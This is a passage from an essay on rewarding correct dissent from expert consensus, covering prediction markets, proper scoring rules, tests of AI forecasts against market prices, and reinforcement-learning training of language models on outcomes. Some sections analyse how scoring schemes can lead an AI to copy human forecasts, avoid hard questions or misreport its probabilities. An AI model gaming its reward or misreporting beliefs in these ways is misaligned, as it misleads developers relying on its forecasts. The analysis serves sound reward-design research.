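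In April 2012 Corbyn made a bolder forecast, giving an 80% chance to the coldest May in 100 years in east and south-east England, and 90% to one of the five coldest (McCarthy 2012, *The weatherman caught in a media storm*). The Met Office expected temperatures up to mid-May to be normal or slightly above. The first half of the month was very cold, so Corbyn's forecast was closer than the Met Office's for that period. Then the weather turned hot, and the BBC forecaster Hudson called Corbyn's forecast "wide of the mark" (2012, *All eyes on June after an 'average' May*). The average temperature up to 28 May was 0.1 °C above normal, according to Met Office figures quoted in Tabloid Watch's *The coldest May for 100 years?* (2012). At one station in the south-east, the month was 0.8 °C warmer than average (*Maidenhead Meteorological Observations for May 2012*, 2012).

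Piers Corbyn also rejected expert opinion on subjects other than weather forecasting. *Jeremy Corbyn wants to run Labour* (Lusher, 2015) describes Piers as denying man-made climate change, and during the COVID-19 pandemic he called the coronavirus a hoax. His 1990 bets gave others good reason to test his secret forecasting method, but little reason to believe his theory of why it worked and none to trust him about viruses.

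### Betting on replications

The best evidence on science betting comes from psychology. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science!*, this work began with a conversation in a bar. The economist Anna Dreber wondered how well her instincts could identify false findings, and her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer mentioned Hanson's paper. In 2012 they and their colleagues arranged to run betting markets alongside the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments.

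Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, gave researchers money to trade coupons that paid out if a replication succeeded. Of the 41 completed replications, 16 (39%) succeeded. The final price was on the right side of 50% in 29 cases (71%), while the traders' average answer in a survey before trading was right in 58%. This result is useful but modest, because predicting failure every time would have been right in 61% of cases. The traders were also too optimistic, with an average price of about 55%.

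Dreber, Pfeiffer and other researchers later ran similar markets on economics experiments and on social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and average survey answers at 0.56, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging many informed opinions rather than from betting.

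The traders in these markets were researchers, so the price measures expert consensus. The price pointed to the wrong outcome in 12 of the first 41 cases, and in those cases the money went to traders who had bet against the majority. Hanson wanted correct dissent to be paid like this, and the payment came once the replication was done rather than a century later. But these markets only cover whether a particular result will replicate.

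Dreber and colleagues also used the prices to estimate how likely each hypothesis had been before anyone tested it, and the median was 9%. If experiments detect 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones, then testing 100 hypotheses that each have a 9% chance of being true would confirm about 7 true ones and 4.5 false ones. Roughly four in ten positive findings would be wrong. Someone who doubts a single striking result in such a field is therefore much more likely to be right than someone who doubts a claim that the whole field has tested many times.

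### Objections and Hanson's own doubts

A philosopher may object that the market rewards agreement with later opinion rather than truth. Hanson cites Charles Peirce, who defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators would finally agree. Hanson does not defend that definition, and argues only that nobody has a better estimate of the truth than later opinion on which to base rewards. His reply is reasonable for questions that a century of experiments will answer, but weaker where opinion may settle for bad reasons, as it did when specialists dismissed stomach bacteria in the 1950s.

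Opinion may also never settle. Hanson suggests adding a third answer, "too vague to judge", so that people can bet on the other two on condition that a verdict is possible. He admits that this fails if it never becomes clear whether opinion will converge. He also proposes that historians take a random sample of scientific questions from past centuries and count how many now have agreed answers, because the belief that disputes get settled may be wishful thinking.

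Another criticism is that science advances through arguments and data that others can inspect, and a price contains neither. A reader of a later post by Hanson objected that betting on a future consensus would encourage researchers to keep their data secret and publish false results. Hanson's 1990 paper partly answers this objection by arguing that a trader who has already bought does best by publishing the evidence and selling after the price moves. The trader therefore has a motive to publish eventually, but also to publish anything that will move the price, true or not.

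Hanson came to doubt that enough people want such markets. In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, written on his blog Overcoming Bias about 25 years after his first proposals, he argues that academia mainly serves to certify people as impressive, so that others can associate with them, and that few of its customers chiefly want accurate answers. He was responding to the writer Scott Alexander, who had proposed a tax of about 10% on winnings to pay for experiments. Hanson argued that too few people bet on theories for a tax to raise much, and that sponsors would need to subsidise the markets. He prefers to subsidise an automated trader that is always ready to buy or sell, and so loses money to people who move the price towards the right answer.

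Experience supports the doubt. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* examined a site that had taken real-money bets on long-term questions for 15 years and judged it dysfunctional. The replication markets attracted traders, but only because the organisers supplied the money.

### Staking reward instead of money

Weak demand for betting markets matters less when training an AI, because the developer wants accurate answers and can take the other side of the AI's bets. The developer would record the experts' probability for a claim, let the AI stake reward at those odds, and settle the bet once the answer is known. The AI could also trade against people on live markets, but the scheme does not require this.

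People avoid betting everything they own, so a large bet is a sign of confidence. But training that maximises average reward doesn't penalise risk, so at 20% odds the AI does best to stake the maximum whether its probability is 21% or 99%. Hanson's automated trader can solve this if it raises the price with each coupon the AI buys. The AI then gains by buying until the price equals its own probability, and the point where it stops reveals what it believes. Reward that the AI chooses not to stake must also keep its value. Otherwise the AI loses nothing by dissenting wrongly, and it will bet on every unlikely claim.

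The judging lottery also works well for training AI. If it takes a $5,000 experiment to settle a claim, the developer can pick one claim in fifty at random, after the AI has committed to its answers, and multiply the gains and losses on that claim by fifty. The expected reward is unchanged, and the average cost falls to $100 per claim. Many people would refuse to be paid this way, but that isn't an obstacle in training an AI. However, rare, large rewards are a noisier signal, so the training would need more examples.

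Letting the AI resell its bets before the claims are settled would work badly, because it would reward the AI for persuading experts. The developer could count only changes of mind among experts who had not seen the AI's arguments, but choosing claims that an experiment can settle soon would be safer.

The odds are another weak point. If the recorded expert probability is out of date or came from a crude average, the AI can profit by finding inaccurate probabilities without knowing anything the experts don't. Corbyn may have made some of his money from William Hill in much the same way.

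## Scoring an AI by how much it improves on the expert forecast

A developer who has recorded the experts' probability for a claim can reward dissent without running a market. The developer asks the AI for its own probability, waits for the outcome, and rewards the AI according to how much closer its probability was to the outcome than the experts' was.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the claim holds and 0.36 if it fails. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores about −0.51 if the claim holds and −0.92 if it fails, and a forecaster who gave what happened a probability of zero scores minus infinity.

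Both rules are strictly proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, define this to mean that a forecaster expects a better score from reporting its real belief than from reporting any other number. For the Brier score the proof is short. A forecaster who believes a claim has probability b, and reports p, expects a penalty of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

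The term b(1 − b) is uncertainty that the forecaster can't remove. The term (p − b)² is zero only when p equals b, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy, in the everyday sense of the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is not a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy also does not register most dissent. If the experts give a claim 90% and an AI gives it 60%, both get the same accuracy score whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

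### Subtracting the experts' score

The AI's reward is the experts' Brier penalty minus its own, where the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the experts say 90% and the AI says 60%, the AI's reward is 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15 if the event happens and 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 if it doesn't.

| | Experts' penalty | AI's penalty | AI's reward |
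|---|---|---|---|
| Claim holds | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Claim fails | 0.81 | 0.36 | +0.45 |

If the AI's belief b is right, the formula for the expected penalty gives (q − b)² + b(1 − b) for the experts' forecast and b(1 − b) for the AI's honest report. The difference, (q − b)², is the AI's expected gain, which here is 0.3², or 0.09. The AI expects the claim to hold, and so to lose reward, six times in ten, but the larger reward when the claim fails more than makes up for this. If the experts were right that the claim had a 90% chance of holding, the AI would lose 0.09 on average.

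More generally, if claims like this one hold with true probability t, the AI's average gain is (q − t)² − (p − t)², which is positive only when t is closer to the AI's report, p, than to the experts' forecast, q. If the two forecasts are 90% and 60%, the AI breaks even when t is 75%. An AI that is right to doubt the experts still loses reward on average if it moves more than twice as far from their forecast as it should.

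Subtracting the experts' score does not change what the AI should report, because the AI's report cannot affect that score. Witkowski and colleagues note that honest reporting stays optimal after adding or subtracting anything that depends only on the outcome and other people's forecasts. They credit the idea to Kilgour and Gerchak, who in 2004 proposed paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others.

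So on a fixed list of questions, an ordinary proper score already credits correct dissent in full. The AI's expected Brier penalty is 0.24 if it reports its true belief of 60% and 0.33 if it copies the experts' 90%. The difference is 0.09, the same as with the subtraction.

Dividing by the experts' score, by contrast, can give the AI a reason to misreport its beliefs. Witkowski and colleagues show that the same problem arises when each forecaster's score is divided by the sum of everyone's scores. Suppose the developer divides the AI's penalty on each question by the experts' penalty. In the example, the experts' penalty is 0.01 if the claim holds and 0.81 if it fails, so the AI's errors count 81 times as heavily when the experts are right. An AI that believed the claim was 60% likely to hold would do best to report about 99%. Dividing the AI's average penalty by the experts' average penalty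 over a long list of questions largely avoids the problem.

### When the AI chooses the questions

The subtraction starts to matter when the AI can choose which claims to forecast. Suppose it can choose between the disputed claim above and one on which it and the experts agree at 99%. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.24 on the disputed claim and 0.01 on the agreed one, so a developer who scores accuracy alone teaches it to pick safe questions. With the subtraction, its expected reward is zero on the agreed claim and 0.09 on the disputed one.

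An AI also gains nothing by copying the expert forecast. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI tested on questions from forecasting sites may find the human forecasts and repeat them. They propose measuring how much better the AI does than the crowd, which would let developers show it the crowd's forecast openly. The AI should see that forecast anyway, because expert opinion is evidence. In these formulas, b is the AI's belief after taking q into account.

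Rewarding the AI for its total gain or its average gain also affects which claims it answers. Suppose it expects to gain 0.09 on one claim and 0.01 on each of ten others. It maximizes its expected average by answering only the first claim, but maximizes its expected total by answering all eleven.

An AI that searches for large disagreements with the experts will find many of its own mistakes, because the claims on which it differs most from them will include those where it has misread the evidence. Even then, the AI will calculate that disagreeing has no negative expected value, since (q − b)² is never below zero. It may need many outcomes to learn how far to trust its own judgment.

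This score also rewards an AI for correcting general faults in the expert forecast. If experts assign 99% probability to a kind of claim that is true 90% of the time, an AI that assigns 90% to every such claim gains an average of 0.0081 per claim without knowing which ones are wrong. This is a fair correction of the experts' overconfidence, but it is not what most people mean by correct dissent. A developer who wants the AI to identify particular errors should first adjust the experts' forecasts to match their track record, then subtract the score of the adjusted forecasts from the AI's score.

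Mistakes in settling the questions have a similar effect. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% for a system that used web search to settle questions automatically. If such a system records 3% of outcomes the wrong way round, claims that are true 99% of the time will be recorded as true only about 96% of the time. An AI could then outscore well-calibrated experts who forecast 99% by forecasting 96%.

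The scoring rule affects which disputes are worth finding. Under the Brier score, a justified nine-point departure from the experts earns 0.0081, wherever it starts. Under the logarithmic score, moving from 99% to 90% earns about 0.145, while moving from 60% to 51% earns about 0.017. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. Predicting every rare event perfectly improves the Brier score on those questions by 0.0475, while improving the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gains about twice as much. The failure of a strong consensus is a rare event, so the Brier score steers an AI towards questions that experts already regard as open. The logarithmic score gives more reward for correctly challenging a near-certainty, but one confident mistake or wrongly settled question can cancel the gains from hundreds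 of good forecasts.

### What a bonus for dissent does

A developer might still want to pay something extra for correct dissent. Suppose the AI receives a bonus of c(q − p) whenever the experts prove wrong, so that the bonus grows the further its report lies below theirs. The AI expects the experts to be wrong with probability 1 − b. The part of its expected reward that depends on its report is now

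−(p − b)² + c(1 − b)(q − p)

Raising p slightly changes this at a rate of −2(p − b) − c(1 − b). Setting the rate to zero gives the best report:

p = b − c(1 − b)/2

When c is 0.5, an AI whose true estimate is 60% reports 50%. An AI that agrees with the experts' 90% forecast reports 87.5%, so it appears less confident than they are when it isn't. A developer who knows c can calculate the AI's true estimate from its report only if that estimate is above 20%, because the AI reports zero for anything lower.

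A safer way for the developer to emphasise dissent is to multiply the whole reward, both gains and losses, by a weight chosen before anyone knows the outcome. For example, claims that experts rate above 95% might count ten times as much as others. The AI's best report stays the same, because multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change which report maximises it.

A weight that depends on the forecasts and the outcome is harder to trust. Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm*, simulated a contest among scientific experts that uses such a weight. Experts earn more when the result surprises them less than it surprises their peers. The rule then multiplies this reward by how widely the experts' scores differ, so no one earns anything on a question where everyone made the same forecast. Each expert's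 own forecast affects that spread and therefore the weight.

A more serious weakness is that the experts vote on what the outcome was. The researchers used a vote because specialists often dispute what an experiment showed, and they reduced the payment when the vote was close. In the simulation, experts whose forecasts failed badly could deny the result. The group still moved towards the true theory as long as the experts cared enough about the reward and their bias stayed below a threshold. Above that threshold, a mistaken majority can outvote the one member who was right. The experts who supply the baseline forecast should therefore not also decide what the outcome was.

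### Prizes for the best forecaster

Proper scoring rules make honesty optimal for a forecaster who is trying to maximise her score, but contests usually reward rank. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. She could instead report more than 90% and win if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely.

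When the other forecasters all exaggerate, a forecaster can improve its chance of winning by contradicting them, even if it knows nothing they don't. Suppose 20 forecasters all believe that a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and 19 of them report 100%. If the last one also reports 100%, they all tie, and each has a 5% chance of the prize. If it reports anything lower, it wins outright whenever the claim is false, which doubles its chance to 10%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, make the same point about predicting a surprising scenario, and add that the distortion is worse when there are few questions.

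People do play this way in forecasting contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, estimated his chance of winning as the probability of being accurate divided by the number of competitors making similar predictions.

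A forecaster can take a bigger gamble when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 answering questions about US policy in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. In the extreme case, every answer depends on the election and each candidate has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes one candidate will win and answers with certainty scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The gambler's average score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but the gambler beats every honest forecaster half the time.

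A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the best score is running such a contest, even if none of the models gambles deliberately. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so no single event can decide all the results.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They instead propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises with the margin between their own score and the others' average. When there are many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. Developers training an AI seldom need to award a single prize, though, so they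 can reward the AI for its margin over the experts on each question.

### AI forecasts against market prices

Several groups have tested whether an AI's disagreements are informative by comparing its forecasts with prediction market prices, which serve as q.

The measured improvement depends heavily on the baseline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models without web search 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Answering every question with the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216. The models would have earned a small reward for beating that baseline, which ignores what each question is about. The study did not compare the models with market prices, so it provides no evidence that they can correct informed opinion.

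*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 questions from Manifold, where people bet play money, and compared each model's forecasts with the market prices on the date its training data ended. The models did much worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high. The gap looks wider when the models' average forecast is compared with the final price (Brier scores of 0.266 and 0.098), but that comparison is unfair because the final price reflects later news. A developer should record the experts' forecast at the moment the AI makes its own.

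#### Strength of consensus

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) examined when AI forecasts do best. Ten models forecast 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The models could not see the market prices. The study measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so positive skill means the model beat the market price.

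Across all markets, every model with web search did worse than the market price. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a skill score of −0.068, and the worst had −0.615. The results varied greatly with how strongly the market price favored one outcome.

| Price of the likelier answer | Claude Opus 4.5's skill | Models that beat the price | Claude's disagreements of over 20 points that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
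| 50–60% | +0.301 | 7 of 10 | 80.9% of 68 |
| 60–70% | +0.074 | 2 of 10 | 65.4% of 52 |
| 70–90% | −0.188 | 0 of 10 | No figure |
| Over 90% | −0.692 | 0 of 10 | 19.8% of 81 |

Claude's large disagreements with the market were usually right when the market was undecided and usually wrong when it was confident. These errors do not necessarily mean that an AI should defer to a strong consensus. Claude may have been right to have doubts and lost because it overstated them, which the break-even rule penalises. If prices above 90% had been accurate, the unlikely answer would have come true less than 10% of the time, but in the cases where Claude objected, it came true 19.8% of the time. This evidence is thin, because the 81 forecasts produced only about 16 successes, and some of them concern the same market at different dates.

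The good results on undecided markets also call for caution. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and 73% of their markets ended in "no", so a model that generally leaned towards "no" could look well informed. With web search, Claude beat the price by 0.167 just after markets opened, when few people had traded, but trailed it by 0.829 just before they closed. It also did better on sports and economic statistics than on politics and financial markets.

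#### Trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a selected set of markets. The researchers argue that profit shows a model was right where the crowd was wrong.

All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake. Their share of profitable settled bets ranged from 15.4% to 51.9%. For the last four weeks, the same models could also trade on Polymarket, where they could look for markets themselves, and they lost only 1.1% on average there. The smaller loss may reflect a better choice of markets, but one of the six never traded on Polymarket and another made only 18 trades.

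The models could not profit from their opinions, but these losses don't show how good the opinions were. A trader loses a few cents on each contract to the gap between buying and selling prices. The models also sold many positions early, and most models lost money on average when they did. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the models' stated probabilities with the prices. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were on the weather, so the test covered a narrow range of knowledge. Related bets could also fail together. An early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in early February, then lost 9% of its account in a few hours when several bets failed at once.

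#### Profit without accuracy

The link between profit and accuracy is looser than it seems. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove that if a forecaster sizes its bets in proportion to p − q, then under the Brier score its average profit before trading costs is

the gain in score over the market + (p − q)²

In one example, the AI says 90%, the market says 50% and the true probability is 60%. The AI's Brier score is on average 0.08 worse than the market's, but betting at the market's fixed price adds (p − q)² to its reward, where p is the AI's forecast and q is the market's. That term is 0.16, so the AI makes an average profit of 0.08. Such a bet is profitable whenever the truth lies on the AI's side of the price, however much the AI exaggerates, whereas the AI's score beats the market's only if the truth lies more than halfway from the price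 to the AI's forecast. A developer who wants believable probabilities should reward the AI for improving on the market's score. Hanson's automated trader already does this, because its price rises as the AI buys, which exactly cancels the (p − q)² term.

Gu and colleagues then simulated trades from 94,453 forecasts by 18 combinations of model and prompt, using past prices on Kalshi and Polymarket. Five of the 18 had reliably better Brier scores than the market and would have returned between 26% and 39% on the money they staked. They were Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five are newer than the models in *TimeSeek* and the six that lost money in *Prediction Arena*, and their results are the best evidence so far that an AI's disagreements with a market can be informative on average. GPT-5.5, with one of its prompts, would have returned 16.8%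 despite a slightly worse score than the market's. The researchers calculated that its inaccuracy lowered that return by 15.4 percentage points and its distance from the market price raised it by 32.2.

Disagreements of 50 points or more were mostly wrong. Gu and colleagues grouped them by size and by type of model in an earlier set of twelve models, and the AI was right 3% to 34% of the time, depending on the group. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 would still have profited from theirs, because a contract that costs a few cents pays a dollar when the consensus is wrong, but the profit came from a handful of wins. Those two were the only models of the twelve to match the market's accuracy, and they stayed within 15 points of the price about nine times in ten. The other ten differed from the price by more than 15 points more often, and all of them scored worse than the price.

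The simulation assumed that the AI's trades would not move prices. As a check, the researchers had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Trading $200 for less than a month is too small a test to establish a lasting advantage. One of the researchers also works for Kalshi's research arm. The model sold contracts as prices moved, so part of its profit came from other traders changing their minds.

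### How far a market price stands in for expert opinion

Lee and colleagues, citing the economist Charles Manski, note that a market price narrows traders' average belief only to a range. If every trader stakes the same sum on whichever side looks cheap to them, a price of 60 cents shows only that 60% of them put the chance above 60%. Their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. In real markets, some traders also stake far more than others, and the price in a little-used market may be out of date.

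The traders are also not necessarily experts. In the cases Gu and colleagues describe where models beat the market price, the models' forecasts often seem to have agreed with those of specialists. In late January 2026, Kalshi traders put a 98% chance on Dallas getting more than two inches of rain that month. Gemini 3 put it at 22%, having found National Weather Service figures showing about half an inch so far and less than an inch to come. It also found that the market gave a higher chance to more than three inches than to more than two, which is inconsistent because any total above three inches is also above two. The rain fell short of two inches, and a bet against the price would have returned 1,900%.

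Another success came from reading the rules carefully. After the US government announced a large release from its oil reserve, traders expected the next official figure to fall below 415 million barrels. In the live trial, Gemini 3 worked out that the figure would describe stocks at 7 a.m. on a Friday, before the oil had started to move. It bought 81 contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87 cents. Reading rules carefully is a useful skill, but it doesn't require disagreeing with anyone about how the world works.

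Markets also cover the wrong subjects for testing scientific dissent. The tests above drew mainly on sports, weather, politics, economic figures and cryptocurrency, where questions settle within days or months. The replication markets were closer to the right subject, but a simple survey of the researchers did almost as well as the market. For claims about the causes of a disease, a developer could therefore ask specialists for their probabilities, record the answers before the AI makes its forecast, and adjust them for the specialists' past overconfidence.

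## Training language models on how events turned out

The comparisons with market prices tested models that were already trained. A developer can also use the same scores as the reward during training. The model then forecasts thousands of events from the evidence people had beforehand and learns from the results.

### One training cycle

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) freeze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generate a yes-or-no question about an event that might happen after that date. The model being trained reads only articles published by the cutoff, reasons in writing, and gives a probability. A separate model, which never sees the forecast and does not change during training, reads later articles and records the outcome. The researchers discard any question that this second model cannot settle with confidence. A proper scoring rule then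 turns the probability and the outcome into a reward.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on whether the Trump administration will announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, with a cutoff of 15 January. Suppose the model answers four times, with 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and no announcement comes. The Brier penalties are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, with an average of 0.175. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with that average. It makes the reasoning behind the 10% and 20% answers more likely, barely changes the 40% answer, and makes the 70% answer less likely.

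On any single question, the boldest forecast on the right side always earns the highest reward, and here that forecast is 10%. Overconfidence lowers the model's reward only over many questions, when events it gave a 10% chance happen more than one time in ten. Repeating the same questions does not help correct overconfidence. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, showed their model each question only once because it memorised the outcomes on further passes.

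The model states a probability because rewarding only correctness would reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared two models on factual questions with incomplete evidence. The first was rewarded only for correct answers, while the second was also penalized according to the Brier score of its stated confidence. Both answered 62 to 63% of the questions correctly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

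### What the training achieved

Most of this work started from a 2025 experiment in which Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated from news. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. To limit leakage, they set every test forecast after the last training outcome and had another model look for news articles that revealed too much.

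Those models read news that the developers had collected for them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, instead trained a model to search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations before forecasting. Their system, AlphaBet, also handles questions with more than two possible answers. Its Brier scores are the sum of the squared errors for all the answers, so they range from 0 to 2.

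| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Brier score before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | Polymarket price: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained model seven times larger: 0.211 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | 0.186 | 0.165 | Always answering with the base rate: 0.204 |
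| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | 0.731 | 0.626 | Equal chances for every answer: 0.771 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because each experiment used its own test questions. The *Future-as-Label* row covers 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before training, the model scored 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

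All four models improved, but none became better than informed people. The 2025 model was still much less accurate than Polymarket's prices. AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about a third less probability than the crowd did, on a geometric average. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it search the web through filters that blocked later information. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, against 0.189 for the crowd (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, although the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which the market was still uncertain.

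If the reward had been the improvement on the crowd's score, all three of these models would have averaged a negative reward, so the training experiments offer little evidence about correct dissent. The newer commercial models in the simulated trades by Gu and colleagues did better, so this is not a limit on AI forecasting in general. The 2025 model made a simulated profit of $52 by betting one share on each test question, but the trading simulations showed that a forecaster can profit from bets while being less accurate than the market.

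#### Better probabilities or better knowledge

A model can improve its score by learning how often things happen in general, without learning to recognise the cases where others are wrong. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 28.5% of the test events occurred, and the trained models moved many of their forecasts towards low probabilities. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the improvement into three parts: less systematic bias, less random noise and more information about the particular event. For the model trained with the Brier score, they estimated an improvement of about 10%, of which reduced bias accounted for 5.8 percentage points and better information for 3.7. For the model trained with the logarithmic score, better information accounted for only 1.3 points.

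Ye and colleagues measured separately how training improved GLM-4.5-Air's searching and its forecasting. They collected the articles that the model found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set without searching. Given the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 lower (lower is better). When the same version forecast from both sets, its score was only 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the articles found after training. With no articles, the trained version's score was still 0.035 lower than the untrained version's. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and part of it needed no evidence about the event.

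A model needs this skill before anyone can take its disagreements seriously, but it is not the same as discovering that a particular expert claim is false.

The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the model's reasoning. Afifi and colleagues show a run in which their trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected pages that the model tried to read, so the model relied on an August 2024 article about the coming US election and reasoned about what Trump might do if he won. It forecast a 20% chance of a meeting. No meeting took place, so its Brier penalty was only 0.04. Over many questions, such reasoning should lower the model's reward, but on this one it would have earned more than a careful forecast of 40%.

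#### Differences too small to matter

Afifi and colleagues report that their model had a lower average penalty than Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 compared with 0.256. A single question could account for that difference. If one model forecasts 20% and the other 80%, their penalties differ by 0.60, which changes an average over 265 questions by 0.0023. Their stronger result is that training reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and outcome rates from 0.185 to 0.128. Training also raised the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%.

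It is also unclear whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score works better for training. In the main comparison, the model trained with the Brier score did slightly better (0.1648 against 0.1653, where lower is better). But when the researchers trained three models with each rule, changing only the random seed, the logarithmic score did better on average (0.1651 against 0.1662). Training with any of the five scoring rules they tried improved on the untrained model, and the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the top two.

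AlphaBet's score of 0.626 is likewise indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624 on the same questions. The 2025 model has a larger lead over OpenAI's o1, 0.190 to 0.202, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 2025 model combined seven forecasts per question.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

In the tariff example, the size of each update depended on how far an attempt's score was from the group's average. The original version of GRPO also divides that distance by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. This division keeps updates similar in size across questions. In forecasting, it also changes the probability that the model learns to report.

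Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80%, and the model's attempts are 78%, 80% and 82%. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are about 0.048, 0.040 and 0.032. If it does not, they are about 0.608, 0.640 and 0.672, a spread four times as wide. Without the division, a "no" therefore pushes the forecast down four times as hard as a "yes" pushes it up. Since "yes" is four times as common, the pushes cancel and the forecast stays at 80%. The division makes every push equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes move the forecast above 80%.

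Ye and colleagues derive the resulting target for large groups of attempts. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

trained probability of an outcome ∝ supported probability ÷ spread of scores if that outcome occurs

If the spreads are in the ratio 1 to 4, dividing by them gives 0.8/1 = 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2/4 = 0.05 for the minority outcome. The target for "yes" is then 0.8/0.85, or about 94%, and the minority outcome falls from 20% to about 6%.

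The drift may continue, because once the attempts gather around 94%, the spreads are in a ratio of about 1 to 16 and the same formula gives a target above 98%. The proof covers only the direction of an update at one moment, so it does not establish where a training run will end. With other patterns of spread, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability among several outcomes.

The minority outcome is often the important one for dissent. If experts give a claim a 94% chance and the model has good grounds for 80%, reporting 80% should earn about 0.02 more on average than reporting 94%. But the division trains the model to report 94% too, so it no longer disagrees. If the model rightly put the claim below 50%, the division would exaggerate its dissent instead.

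Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. Under a logarithmic reward, the Brier score was worse with the division (0.779) than without it (0.687). Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gave the highest probability to the right answer, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

In the 2025 experiment, this damage took the form of extreme forecasts. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0.000 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with the French president. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or produced fragments, and the researchers had to add penalties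 for gibberish.

### What slow feedback costs

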